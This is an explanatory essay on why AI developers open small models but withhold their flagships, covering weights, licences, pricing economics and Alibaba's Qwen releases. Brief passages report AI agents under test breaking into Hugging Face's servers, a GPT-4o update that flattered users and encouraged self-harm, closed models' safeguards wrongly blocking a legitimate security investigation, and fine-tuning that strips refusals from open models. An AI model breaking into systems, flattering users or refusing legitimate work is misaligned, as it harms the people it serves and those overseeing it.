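# Open Small Models, Closed Flagships: Why AI Developers Withhold the Weights of Their Best Models

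## What a tiered release is and how a model can be partly withheld

In a tiered release, a company publishes some of its artificial intelligence models for anyone to download but keeps the most capable one closed. This is common among AI developers. The models are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and many tools for writing code. Google, for example, publishes a family of models called Gemma and sells access to a stronger family called Gemini. The software analyst firm RedMonk, in *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026), counted 51% of the 96 models it tracks as open in some fashion, and noted that several developers had switched between open and closed from one version to the next.

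### Weights, and what a person can do with them

A developer can publish or withhold a model's weights, which are the numbers used in the very long series of arithmetic operations that makes up a language model. During training, the developer feeds the model an enormous quantity of text and adjusts the weights slightly each time the model predicts the text badly. The finished weights hold whatever the model has learned, and they fit in a file, though it can be a large one. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and Willison (2026), a programmer who reviews new models on his weblog, gave the download size as 1.56 terabytes.

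An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, though the licence may limit how they can be used. A closed model is available only through services its developer controls, such as a chatbot's website or an API, the paid interface through which customers' software sends requests to a hosted model. "Open source" is a stronger claim than "open weight", though journalists often use it to mean the same thing. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves the term for models released with their training data and code, so that others could study or rebuild them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the account of training data requested by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source.

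An API customer sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back. The developer can see the request, decides what to block, sets the price, and may replace the model or stop offering it. A person who holds the weights doesn't depend on the developer for any of this. They can run the model on their own machines without an internet connection, which keeps patient records or client files in the building, and they can use the same version for years. They can also look inside the model. Some research into how models work needs direct access to the weights, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that an API does not give that access. Holders of the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples, to improve it in a language with few speakers or in the vocabulary of a trade. Some closed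 developers sell fine-tuning too, but on their own servers and under their own rules.

People who run a model themselves can also remove its safeguards. Developers of closed models usually screen requests and answers with filters, which are separate programs. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) observes that anyone running the model themselves can trivially switch these off. Refusals trained into the weights are harder to remove, but enough fine-tuning undoes them too, and people have already made thousands of variants of open text models to do this. Legitimate users, as well as criminals, may want a model without filters. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, whose website hosts many open models. According to CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation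 and can lack oversight*, safeguards on the leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's investigation because they misidentified it as an attack, so the company used open-weight models instead.

People who can download a model's weights may still be unable to run it. Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model with about a trillion weights, takes up 595 gigabytes, and Willison expected that it could be run at home on a pair of $10,000 computers. K3 is well over twice that size. Most people will therefore use the biggest open models through a third-party host, a company that runs someone else's open-weight model and sells access to it. This is much like using a closed model, except that the customer can choose among hosts. Soon after K3's weights came out, seven providers were offering it on the marketplace OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own price.

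A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights, because it cannot reach copies on other people's disks. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month. It could take the file down or publish a better one, but every existing copy would go on working. Size makes some difference. The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, noted in July 2024 that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be legally ordered to take a model down. When a small model runs on someone's laptop,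 there is no such operator to order.

Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional". A developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one, so a company that decides to stop opening its models can only withhold later ones. Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, did this in 2026, when it opened one of its Max flagships in August and kept the next one closed in November.

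### Five ways to withhold part of a model

Google divides its models by size, releasing the weights of the small Gemma models and selling access to the larger Gemini. Developers often make a small model from a large one by distillation, which means training the small model on the large one's answers to many questions, sometimes millions. The small model gains considerable ability without a comparable amount of new data. RedMonk gives Gemma as an example. Distillation requires only the large model's answers and not its weights, so a competitor can attempt it through an API. Closed developers forbid this in their terms of service, and RedMonk attributes US companies' growing reluctance to publish weights partly to fear of such copying.

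A developer can also withhold a model's weights temporarily. In a delayed release, it sells access first and publishes the weights later, often once a successor exists, as xAI has done with older versions of its Grok model. Moonshot waited less than two weeks, putting Kimi K3.1 Pro on its API on 23 October 2026 and publishing the weights on 4 November. RedMonk found that Chinese developers typically take 10 to 14 days, while American ones have frequently taken a hundred or more, if they published at all. It also argues that delays once came largely from safety reviews and are now much more likely to be commercial. The length of a delay does not show whether the reason is safety or revenue, though. Casper and colleagues recommend a period of partial access before full release on safety grounds, because it lets a developer notice unexpected uses while it can still act on them. A company that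 sells access during that period also earns revenue from it.

A developer can also give everyone the whole file but restrict its use through the licence. The French company Mistral AI, for instance, has published models that large companies may use only after obtaining a commercial licence.

A developer may also withhold functions by publishing a model that does less than the one it sells. The published model might handle only text while the hosted version also reads images, or it might accept a shorter context, the amount of text a model can take in at once. OpenAI's gpt-oss models handle only text, although the models in ChatGPT when gpt-oss was released could also interpret images. Anything that runs outside the weights, such as a search tool, stays on the developer's servers unless the developer publishes it separately.

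In capability removal, the developer leaves out training data or functions so that the released version can do less. The purpose is usually safety. If fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals, leaving dangerous material out of its training is a more durable protection. Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the measured effect was modest. *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, in the newspaper Metro Libre, reports that the published model solved 81% of the problems on a hard test of cyber skills, against 90.5% for a version without the restriction. V4.1 Flash, from the Chinese competitor DeepSeek, scored 85.7% on the same test, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* on the technology site ITHome. Moonshot designed and ran the test itself, so the figures are better evidence of the direction of the effect than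 of its size.

Research on filtering training data has also had mixed results. Casper and colleagues report that removing material on whole fields of science, such as the biology relevant to weapons, can substantially reduce what a model knows, and that one such method used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. Another team tried filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Filtering is especially difficult in cybersecurity because the knowledge needed to attack a system overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to defend it.

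Developers can easily combine these methods. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro with a twelve-day delay, a gap in its training data and a licence with conditions for large companies, yet Moonshot still counts as one of the more open developers.

### What three kinds of licence allow

Licences for open-weight models differ mainly in whom they exclude. Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence that was used for ordinary software long before it was applied to models. It requires little more than that copies include the licence and its notices. The Open Source Initiative has approved it, and the Initiative's criteria rule out discrimination against any group of people or field of work. A research-only licence permits study but not commercial use. A revenue-gated licence lets most users run the weights freely but sets conditions for companies above a stated revenue. The table compares Apache 2.0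 with two of Mistral AI's licences.

| Licence | A student writing a thesis | A start-up building a product | A large cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | May use, modify and republish the model | May build on it and sell the result | May host it and charge for access, and owes the developer nothing |
| Research-only (Mistral AI Research License) | May use and modify it for the thesis | May not use it, even for a trial meant to lead to revenue | May not host it for others, paid or free |
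| Revenue-gated (Mistral AI's modified MIT licence) | May do as under Apache 2.0, unless employed by a company above the limit | May do as under Apache 2.0 while company revenue stays within $20 million a month | Has no rights without a separate agreement |

Mistral AI's research licence covers the text that the model produces as well as the model itself, so a company could not use a student's copy to write its reports. A user who breaks the terms loses the licence and has to delete every copy.

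The revenue limit comes from Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which adapts another standard software licence. The limit is based on the whole company's global revenue in the preceding month. It also applies to versions modified by third parties, so a large firm cannot avoid it by downloading someone else's fine-tuned copy. A firm above the limit may ask Mistral for a commercial licence or use the model on Mistral's own hosted service. Either way, the large customers, who have the most to spend, deal with the developer.

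Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement from any company that sells hosted models and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve consecutive months. That is a twelfth of Mistral's threshold, but it applies only to hosts. A supermarket chain with billions in sales could run K3 for its own staff without a separate agreement, which Mistral's licence would forbid. The newsletter Interconnected called the figure "comically low" and judged that almost all cloud platforms that resell models already exceed it. Moonshot's terms have tightened since July 2025, when the licence for its K2 model only required large commercial users to display the model's name in their products.

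The legal force of all these licences is uncertain. RedMonk notes that the law has not settled whether copyright covers weights, and the standard open-source licences rest on copyright. A licence also restrains only people who intend to obey it, so it can stop a cloud company with lawyers and a public list of products but will do very little about an anonymous user with a copy of the file.

### Why open weights are contested

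Supporters of open weights say they limit the power of a few companies. Tse and colleagues, in a joint framework from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, argue that open weights lower the cost of entering the market and let people in poorer countries study and adapt advanced models instead of renting them. In July 2026, US officials raised the idea of banning American companies from using Chinese models. A group of companies including Microsoft and Nvidia then published a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. RedMonk counted 235 corporate signatories by the end of the week. Anthropic, which develops the closed Claude models, did not sign.

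The case against releasing weights is that a release can't be undone. Anthropic was able to ban accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons because their requests passed through its own servers. No one can monitor the use of a downloaded model this way. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

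The strength of either argument depends on who can run the model. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, since serving and modifying them takes a great deal of computing power and expertise. These requirements also limit how widely those models can spread power. Small models bring both the benefit and the danger to more people, but each copy can do less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk for models not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

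*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes sorting releases into tiers by demonstrated safety. Companies that sort them by what they can sell often end up with similar tiers, because the most capable model is usually both the most valuable and the most dangerous to release. It is therefore hard to infer a company's motive from its pattern of releases alone. The question is whether the need to earn money is more likely than concern about safety to stop developers from opening frontier models, those among the most capable of their day.

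## Why a company would give away a small model and sell its best one

Companies sold better and worse versions of the same product long before language models existed, and economists have worked out when this is profitable. Their theory explains the price of the flagship. The reason to give away the smaller model depends on what else the company sells, and how long the company can keep selling its best model this way depends on what its rivals give away.

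### Selling two versions of one product

Software, films and language models are expensive to make and cheap to copy, so the cost of a copy is a poor guide to its price. Shapiro and Varian (1998), in the notes to their business textbook *Information Rules*, start from what different customers would pay. In one example, a publisher sells information that loses value with time. Forty impatient customers would pay $100 to have it immediately and $40 to have it later. Sixty patient customers would pay $50 and $30. If the publisher offers only the immediate version, its best price is $50, which brings in $5,000 because all 100 customers buy.

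The publisher can do better by adding a delayed version at $30, which the patient customers will buy. That version is worth $40 to the impatient customers, so they would come out $10 ahead by buying it. To keep them on the immediate version, the publisher must leave them at least as well off, so it can charge at most $90 for it. It then takes in $5,400, with $3,600 from the impatient customers and $1,800 from the patient ones.

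This practice is called versioning. The publisher doesn't need to know which customers are impatient, because they sort themselves by what they buy. Although no impatient customer buys the cheap version, its availability forces the publisher to charge $10 less for the better one. If the publisher gave the delayed version away, impatient customers could get $40 of value for free, so the publisher could charge at most $60 for the immediate version, and revenue would fall to $2,400. Versioning is therefore a good reason to sell a small model cheaply, but not to give one away.

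A company sometimes makes a worse version of a product by damaging the better one. Deneckere and McAfee (1996), in *Damaged Goods*, observed that manufacturers do this to part of their output to charge different customers different prices, and that everyone may gain. This can happen when the seller would otherwise set a price that only its richest customers could pay. McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, gives the example of a DVD player on which Sharp, the manufacturer, hid a control. Removing capabilities from a model or releasing a text-only version is similar. A small model is a less clear case because some people would choose it even if the flagship were free, since it costs less to run and can work on a laptop or phone.

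McAfee also showed that selling a damaged version raises profit only when the damage matters much more to customers who would pay a high price than to the others. Profit doesn't rise if every customer values the damaged version at the same proportion of the full product. A law firm that wants a model to work through thousands of documents may lose a great deal by using a small one, while a programmer sorting customer emails may lose almost nothing. *When Is Versioning Optimal for Information Goods?* gives a related rule, under which a monopolist gains by adding a lower version if it would reach a larger share of the market than the better version when each is sold alone at its most profitable price.

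### Earning money from something else

A company can afford to give away one product if it sells another that people use with it. The programmer Joel Spolsky explained corporate spending on open source software this way in *Strategy Letter V* (2002). Two products are complements if people usually buy them together, like cars and petrol. When the price of one falls, demand for the other rises. A company wants its products' complements to be as cheap as possible, and prices stay lowest when many competitors offer much the same thing, so Spolsky wrote that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." IBM, for example, paid for open source software while it was becoming a consulting company, since customers who spend less on software have more need of someone to install it. Spolsky probably owed the idea to Shapiro and Varian, according to *Laws of Tech*, a history of the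 strategy on the writer Gwern's website.

Spolsky's examples include failures. Netscape gave away its web browser to sell server software, but the server business did poorly and its later owner dropped it. Sun Microsystems sold computers, yet it promoted the programming language Java, which let the same program run on any company's machine and so made Sun's computers easier to replace. Giving a product away helps only if the company has a second product that sells, and if the free product doesn't make the second one easy to replace.

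In *The Simple Economics of Open Source*, Lerner and Tirole (2000) found that ordinary economics could explain much of what had at first looked startling about open-source software. Programmers who contribute for free build reputations that help their careers, and companies can have competitive reasons to take part.

For an AI developer, the complement is often computing power. People who build on a free model need machines to run it, which a company with a cloud business can rent to them. Advertising, phones and office software can also be complements. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) contrasts OpenAI, for which having the leading model is the business goal, with Meta, for which advanced AI may be a tool for its other businesses. A software developer interviewed for *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026) said that big companies have other services to sell, but "for small companies,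 the model itself is all they have."

A company can also open part of a product and charge for the rest. *Mixed Source* (Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes, 2009) studies software made up of a base program and extensions that are useless without it. If a company opens the base, users can improve it, but they also get a free product that competes with the paid one. Whether this pays depends on how much users contribute and on the value of the company's other services, such as support. When both are low, the company opens only the extensions. At intermediate levels it opens only the base, and when both are high it opens everything.

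The fit with language models is imperfect because an extension needs its base, whereas a small model works without the flagship and can replace it for some tasks. A closer equivalent of an open base would be a published flagship with paid tools such as search. Still, one result carries over well. When a free outside product already exists, the company often becomes more closed, and if it opens anything, it prefers to open what competes with that product rather than what complements it. By this reasoning, a developer facing a rival's free small model would release a free small model of its own and withhold anything that would make the rival's more useful.

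### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a company has a flagship and a small model. One hundred large customers each value the hosted flagship at 100 and the small model, if it is free, at 40. There are also 10,000 developers who will use whatever is free and each bring the company 0.5 in cloud sales. The values leave out the cost of running the models.

If the company keeps all its models closed, it charges the large customers 100 each and earns 10,000. If it gives away only the small model, the large customers can get 40 of value from it for free, so they will pay at most 60 for the flagship. The company earns 6,000 from them and 5,000 from the developers' cloud use. If it opens the flagship too, other companies can host it, and competition cuts its margin to 5 on each large customer. It then earns 500 from them and 5,000 from the developers.

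Now suppose a rival opens a model worth 90 to the large customers, and the developers move to it. The large customers will then pay only 10 for the flagship, and the company's small model no longer attracts anyone. If the company opens the flagship, which is better than the rival's model, the developers return.

| Strategy | Earnings with no rival open model | Earnings after a rival opens a model worth 90 |
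|---|---|---|
| Close everything | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Open the small model, sell the flagship | 6,000 + 5,000 = 11,000 | 1,000 |
| Open everything | 500 + 5,000 = 5,500 | 500 + 5,000 = 5,500 |

In the first column, giving away the small model loses the company 4,000 in flagship revenue and adds 5,000 in cloud revenue, a net gain of only 1,000. If each developer brought in 0.3 instead of 0.5, the company would earn more by keeping all its models closed, as would a company with no cloud business.

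The price of the flagship cannot exceed its value to a customer minus the value of the best free model to the same customer, whoever released that model. If the flagship is worth 100 and a rival has already given away a model worth 40, the flagship's price is capped at 60, and the company can release its own small model of the same quality without lowering that cap. Releasing a model lowers the cap only if the model is better than what people can already download.

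The example also shows why opening the flagship is a last resort, for when a company has no other model good enough to win the developers back. Suppose the company had a third model, worth 92 to the large customers. It could win the developers back by opening that model and still charge 8 for the flagship, earning 800 + 5,000 = 5,800, which is 300 more than it would earn by opening the flagship. A company should keep its flagship closed as long as the flagship's lead over the model it needs to give away is worth more than the margin it would earn as one host among several.

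### How well the price rule fits

The best-known test came in January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. OpenAI was charging $15 per million input tokens (the word fragments providers use to measure usage) for its closed reasoning model, o1. DeepSeek charged $0.55 for R1. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) concludes that R1 rapidly eroded the premium on reasoning models, and that this premium had reflected market power more than cost. According to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), DeepSeek's prices have since anchored what other providers in China charge, even for customers who never switched. The cap worked on those customers' prices because they could have switched.

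Some evidence points the other way. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, found only a weak relation between a model's price and how much people use it. Closed models kept the valuable tasks, while open models took large volumes of less valuable work. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, reports that use of closed models kept growing in the eighteen months after R1's release.

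These findings fit the rule if "value" includes more than the quality of the answers. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, lists what else a customer buys from an established supplier: integration with other products, a contract it trusts, and applications its staff already know how to use. A bank might find an open model as capable as a closed one and still consider it worth much less. That makes the rule hard to refute, because any high price can be attributed to some unmeasured part of the value. But the rule does predict that as the best free model improves, the price a developer can charge for capability alone should fall, and the developer will have to earn more from these other benefits.

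### The problem of third-party hosts

In the example, 5 is the margin left to a company that opens its flagship while others host it. Third-party hosts don't have to recover the cost of training, so they can set their prices by the cost of renting machines. The training cost can be large. Taboga reports that the Stanford AI Index put the cost of the computing needed to train Llama 3.1-405B, one of Meta's open-weight models, at about $170 million.

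*Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) proposes a marketplace in which hosts compete fully, bidding for customers' requests. The lowest bidder that meets a required standard of quality wins and is paid the second-lowest bid. This gives hosts reason to bid their true costs, so the winner's margin is the gap between its own cost and that of the next-cheapest host. In tests, this margin ranged from 10% to 71%, depending on the task and the standard. In such a marketplace, the developer of an open model would earn money only if it were an efficient host, and would earn nothing for having made the model.

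Price competition is milder in existing markets. As mentioned in Section 1, most of the hosts offering Kimi K3 on OpenRouter charged Moonshot's own price. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found a similar pattern across popular open-weight models. Most listed prices were within 5% of the developer's official price, while speed varied much more. Hosts seem to compete on service more than on price. But even when hosts match the developer's price, the developer loses a customer's whole payment if that customer moves to a faster host.

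A developer may be able to charge extra for running its own model well. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) reports that the same model can differ between hosts in answer quality, speed and availability, so a careful customer might prefer to buy from the developer. The researchers then built a system that checks each host continuously, and in live use it moved requests from an expensive host to a much cheaper one that had passed its checks. Once customers can measure quality well, the developer may no longer be able to charge extra.

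Very large models typically use only a fraction of their weights at each step (37 billion of 671 billion in R1), but all of the weights have to be ready in the memory of expensive machines. Those machines cost as much idle as busy, so only a host with many customers can serve such a model cheaply. The model's size therefore protects the developer's margin by shutting out many small hosts, but it does little to stop a large cloud company from hosting the model.

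A larger open model also does less to hold down other companies' prices, because it costs more to run even though its weights are free. According to Taboga, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis spent $2,437 running its full set of tests on Kimi K3 and $3,443 on OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol. K3, which Taboga calls "near-frontier," was 29% cheaper, a far smaller discount than R1 had offered, and about half as fast.

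Finally, a developer may not have enough machines to meet demand. Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions after K3's release because it lacked the capacity to serve them. Third-party hosts are of some help to such a company because they serve customers it would otherwise turn away. The developer still has to earn something from these hosts, which is the purpose of a revenue-gated licence aimed at them. Delaying the release of the weights also helps the developer earn revenue, by making it the only host for a time.

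### Formal models of openness

Since 2025, several economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of the decision to open an AI model. These analyses differ in what the developer gains from opening its model and in whether it has competitors.

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) models one developer and one specialist company that adapts the developer's model to its own field. The developer chooses a level of openness between 0 and 1. As openness increases, the developer trades its share of the revenue for a reputational benefit, while the specialist takes on the cost of running the model but spends less on adapting it. A developer with a strong model generally prefers to close it completely, even when the reputational benefit is high, because the model earns enough without the specialist's improvements.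 If the model is weak, the developer opens it partially because customers would not adopt it otherwise. The paper illustrates this with Google, which publishes weaker open models alongside stronger closed ones.

In Qiu and colleagues' formal model, the developer's cost of release rises with both the openness and the performance of the AI model, and it includes managing safety risks. Safety and revenue therefore both give the developer a reason to keep its strongest models closed. The formal model leaves out rival developers, so it doesn't cover what happens when someone else opens a comparable model.

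*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) models a technology company that competes with a free alternative. The company owns some of the software applications that could use a language model, and outsiders own the rest. Each period, it can sell outsiders access to its model or irreversibly open it. Opening the model gives up immediate revenue, but outsiders then improve it, which benefits the company's own applications. The company opens its model if its lead over the best open model is below a threshold, and otherwise keeps it closed. While it sells access, it charges less than would maximise its immediate revenue, because every customer it drives away helps the free alternative improve.

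A company's incentive to release a model's weights also depends on what share of the model's applications it owns. A company with few applications has little use for outside improvements and prefers to sell access, while one that owns most of them can make the improvements itself. Companies in between have the strongest reason to release the weights. Habibi argues that even the largest technology companies are in this middle group, because language models have so many uses that no company owns more than a modest share of them.

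Habibi compared this with 86 actual models. For every 10 points by which a model beat the best open one on MMLU, a 100-point test of general knowledge, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to open it. The model's absolute score made almost no difference once he accounted for its lead over the best open model. Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely to open a model than other for-profit developers, all else equal. These are correlations in a small sample from before 2025, and test scores existed mainly for the better-known models.

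The weakest part of the theory is the assumption that outsiders' use improves an open model, because running a downloaded model sends nothing back to its developer. Habibi offers indirect support for the assumption, finding that researchers on language models became considerably more active on the code-sharing site GitHub after Meta released its first LLaMA model in February 2023. Meta could presumably use some of the additional research, but the finding doesn't show how much Meta benefited.

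A third account concerns customers who might leave. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, whose current version dates from November 2026, describe a developer that sells access to a company building an application. In a second period a rival offers a similar model at a low price. The application's builder has by then learned how to get good results from the first developer's model, which is a reason to stay. But the more openly the first developer shared its tools and documentation, the more of the builder's work carries over to the rival. The builder stays if

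*k* × *Q* ≥ *η*,

where *Q* is the effort it put into its application in the first period, *k* is the strength of the learning that results, and *η* is the developer's openness.

The developer has three strategies. In "Harvest" it opens fully, charges a high fee and lets the customer go later. In "Defend" it charges the same high fee but restricts openness just enough to keep the customer. In "Dominate" it charges a low fee, which encourages so much use and learning that it can be more open and still keep the customer. As learning becomes stronger, the best strategy can move from Harvest to Defend and then to Dominate, so openness falls and then rises. With one set of illustrative values from Xu and colleagues (a maximum openness of 0.55, fees of 2 or 0.8 and a learning strength of 0.03), their formulas give total earnings of about 25 for Harvest, 36 for Defend and 26 for Dominate. The developer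 would therefore choose Defend and set openness at about 0.32, well under the maximum.

This account assumes that the two models are about equally capable. It also leaves out third-party hosts and customers who run the model themselves, so in it a fully open developer can still charge a high fee for every use. That is unrealistic for a flagship that anyone can download. The results apply better to how much a developer shares around its paid service than to whether it publishes the weights of its best model.

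### Why followers gain more than leaders

In the worked example, the rival gave away its model, which was worth 90, because it would have earned little by selling it. If both companies had charged for access, the flagship's owner could always have asked up to 10 more than the rival and kept the large customers. The rival would have had to keep cutting its price until it earned almost nothing. Giving the model away cost it almost no revenue and won it the 10,000 developers, worth 5,000 in cloud sales. The leader would have given up half its earnings if it had opened its flagship before the rival's release.

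Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes similarly found that, in ordinary software, companies with low-quality products are generally more willing to open part of them. They also found that when two competitors are close in quality, one tends to open something while the other stays closed, because similar products sold the same way would compete more fiercely.

But the rival that trails the leader gains from opening its model only because it has cloud services to sell. A start-up that is also behind but sells only access to its model would lose little by opening it and might also gain little. The developer interviewed for *From OSS to Open Source AI* expected start-ups to stay closed for this reason, and in Habibi's theory small companies do. A start-up can still hope for a reputation that attracts investors and staff, or for licence fees from hosts. The theories are least clear about this case.

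Investors seem to have judged companies partly by what they sell besides models. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, shares in Zhipu and MiniMax, two other Chinese developers that mainly sell models, fell by 35.1% and 17.1% over the three-day window that Taboga examined. Alibaba lost 0.7% and Tencent 1.3%, although both have large AI laboratories, and Xiaomi gained 3.9%. Taboga doesn't attribute these changes to K3 alone, because other news moved markets on the same days, including a fall in semiconductor shares.

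### What to look for in the cases

If this theory is right, a developer well ahead of the best free model should keep its flagship closed. It should become more willing to open the flagship when a rival's free model has nearly caught up, and close the next one if it regains a clear lead. Alibaba's reversals during 2026 are a chance to check this.

If a company gives away small models and sells its best one, its free models should stay about as good as its rivals' best free models, and improve when those do. A worse model won't attract developers, while a much better one would needlessly lower the price the company can charge for its flagship. The company should also be willing to release an old flagship once better free models exist, because keeping it closed then protects little revenue.

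Companies with a cloud, advertising or device business are likely to open more of their models than companies that depend on API revenue. Companies that open a flagship without such a business are likely to try to limit who else can host it, through a licence or a delay.

The theory would be weaker if a company far ahead of its rivals published its flagship's weights and had nothing else to sell, or if a company withheld a model no better than those anyone can already download. Withholding such a model would protect almost no revenue, so concern about safety would become a more plausible explanation.

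## Alibaba: Qwen-Max closed, opened and closed again

Alibaba owns shopping sites and a cloud business that rents out computing power. Since 2023 it has also developed Qwen, the most downloaded family of open-weight language models in the world according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. The most capable Qwen models are called Max. Alibaba sold access to Max models without releasing any of their weights until August 2026, when it released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. On 16 November it launched the next one, Qwen4-Max, as a closed model.

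Alibaba has more reason than most developers to give models away, because people who use a free model may rent Alibaba's machines to run it. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company would go ahead with a plan to spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Alam Rakamy's *Alibaba Cloud Unveils Strategic Roadmaps for the Next Generation AI Innovations* reproduces the announcement, in which Alibaba reported more than 300 open models and 600 million downloads. More than a million companies and individuals had used Qwen on Alibaba's development platform, Model Studio, though the announcement doesn't show how many started with a free download. Wu has since set a target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032, and Alibaba designs its own AI chips.

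### The Max models before August 2026

Many Qwen names give the model's size. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, has 35 billion weights and uses about 3 billion of them at each step. The table lists the main releases from late 2025 to early December 2026.

| Date | Model | How Alibaba released it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Closed |
| February 2026 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Open weights, alongside a closed Qwen3.5 model |
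| 17 April 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
| 20 April 2026 | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Closed |
| May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | Closed |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Hosted on 3 August, then open weights for a reduced version under a revenue-gated licence |
| 14 August 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
| 16 November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Closed |
| 4 December 2026 | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |

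The open models of early 2026 were not all small. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.5*, gave the size of the 397-billion-weight model as 807 gigabytes, too big for an ordinary computer. Two months later Alibaba opened a much smaller model, and three days after that it began selling a closed one, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview. In Alibaba's own tests, the closed model had the highest scores on six programming benchmarks, as CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.6-Max preview with stronger instruction-following capabilities* (2026) reported. According to The AI Track's *Alibaba Releases Qwen 3.6 Max Preview, Its Most Powerful AI Model Yet*, it improved on Qwen3.6-Plus, another closed model, and customers could reach it only through Alibaba's chat site and cloud. Qwen3.7-Max followed in May on the same terms. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* gave its price as $2.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million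 output tokens.

Press accounts disagree about how long Alibaba had kept its best models closed. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* dates the practice to late 2025, but a later article from the same newsletter, *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, says Alibaba had kept the Max models closed since the line began in January 2025. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the new model with "earlier Qwen flagships", as if Alibaba had usually opened them.

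Alibaba's own pages resolve most of this disagreement. The Qwen team wrote in the model card for the August download that it was bringing a Max-class model to open release "for the first time". Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.7* had introduced Qwen3.7-Max a few months earlier as "our latest proprietary model". Alibaba had an interest in claiming a first, but independent reporting agrees. The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date* noted in September 2025 that Qwen3-Max was not open. Alibaba had therefore never opened a Max model before August 2026, and in November it returned to withholding the weights. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the word "flagship", which could also mean the largest model that Alibaba had opened.

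### Why Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max

By the summer of 2026, Moonshot and Z.ai had alternated as the leading Chinese developer of open models while Alibaba kept its Max models closed, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Moonshot then launched the open Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Fortune (2026) wrote that it drew more attention worldwide than any model since DeepSeek's R1.

Alibaba (2026) announced Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August. It put the model on its API that day and promised the weights for the following week, so it had only a short period as the sole host. Alibaba did not explain the change of policy in the announcement. Lv (2026), in *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*, attributed it to the success of Chinese companies that had won market share with cheap open models. On this reading, Alibaba gave up some API profit in return for influence among people who build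 agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Lv also cited analysts who expected capable open models to make high API prices hard to sustain, which is the price rule from section 2.

Alibaba's small lead supports this reading. Alibaba claimed only that Qwen3.8-Max "edges out" K3, in Fortune's words, and based that claim on its own tests. With so small a lead, Alibaba probably gave up little revenue by opening the model. It could also hope to win back developers who had moved to K3 and might otherwise have built their products around it.

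Alibaba did have other products to sell. Caixin's *Alibaba Releases New Qwen Model, Consolidates AI Office Tools* (2026) reported that on the day Alibaba announced the model, it merged three workplace agents into QwenWork, a single product for companies. People could use Qwen3.8-Max there from the start. A free flagship could bring customers to Alibaba's cloud and office software, provided that rivals did not use the same weights to build competing products. Alibaba's licence addressed that risk directly.

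### What the August download left out

Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B and sells a model called Qwen3.8-Max. The published model has 2.4 trillion weights and uses 95 billion at each step. The Qwen team describes Qwen3.8-Max as the official version "with more features", based on the same model.

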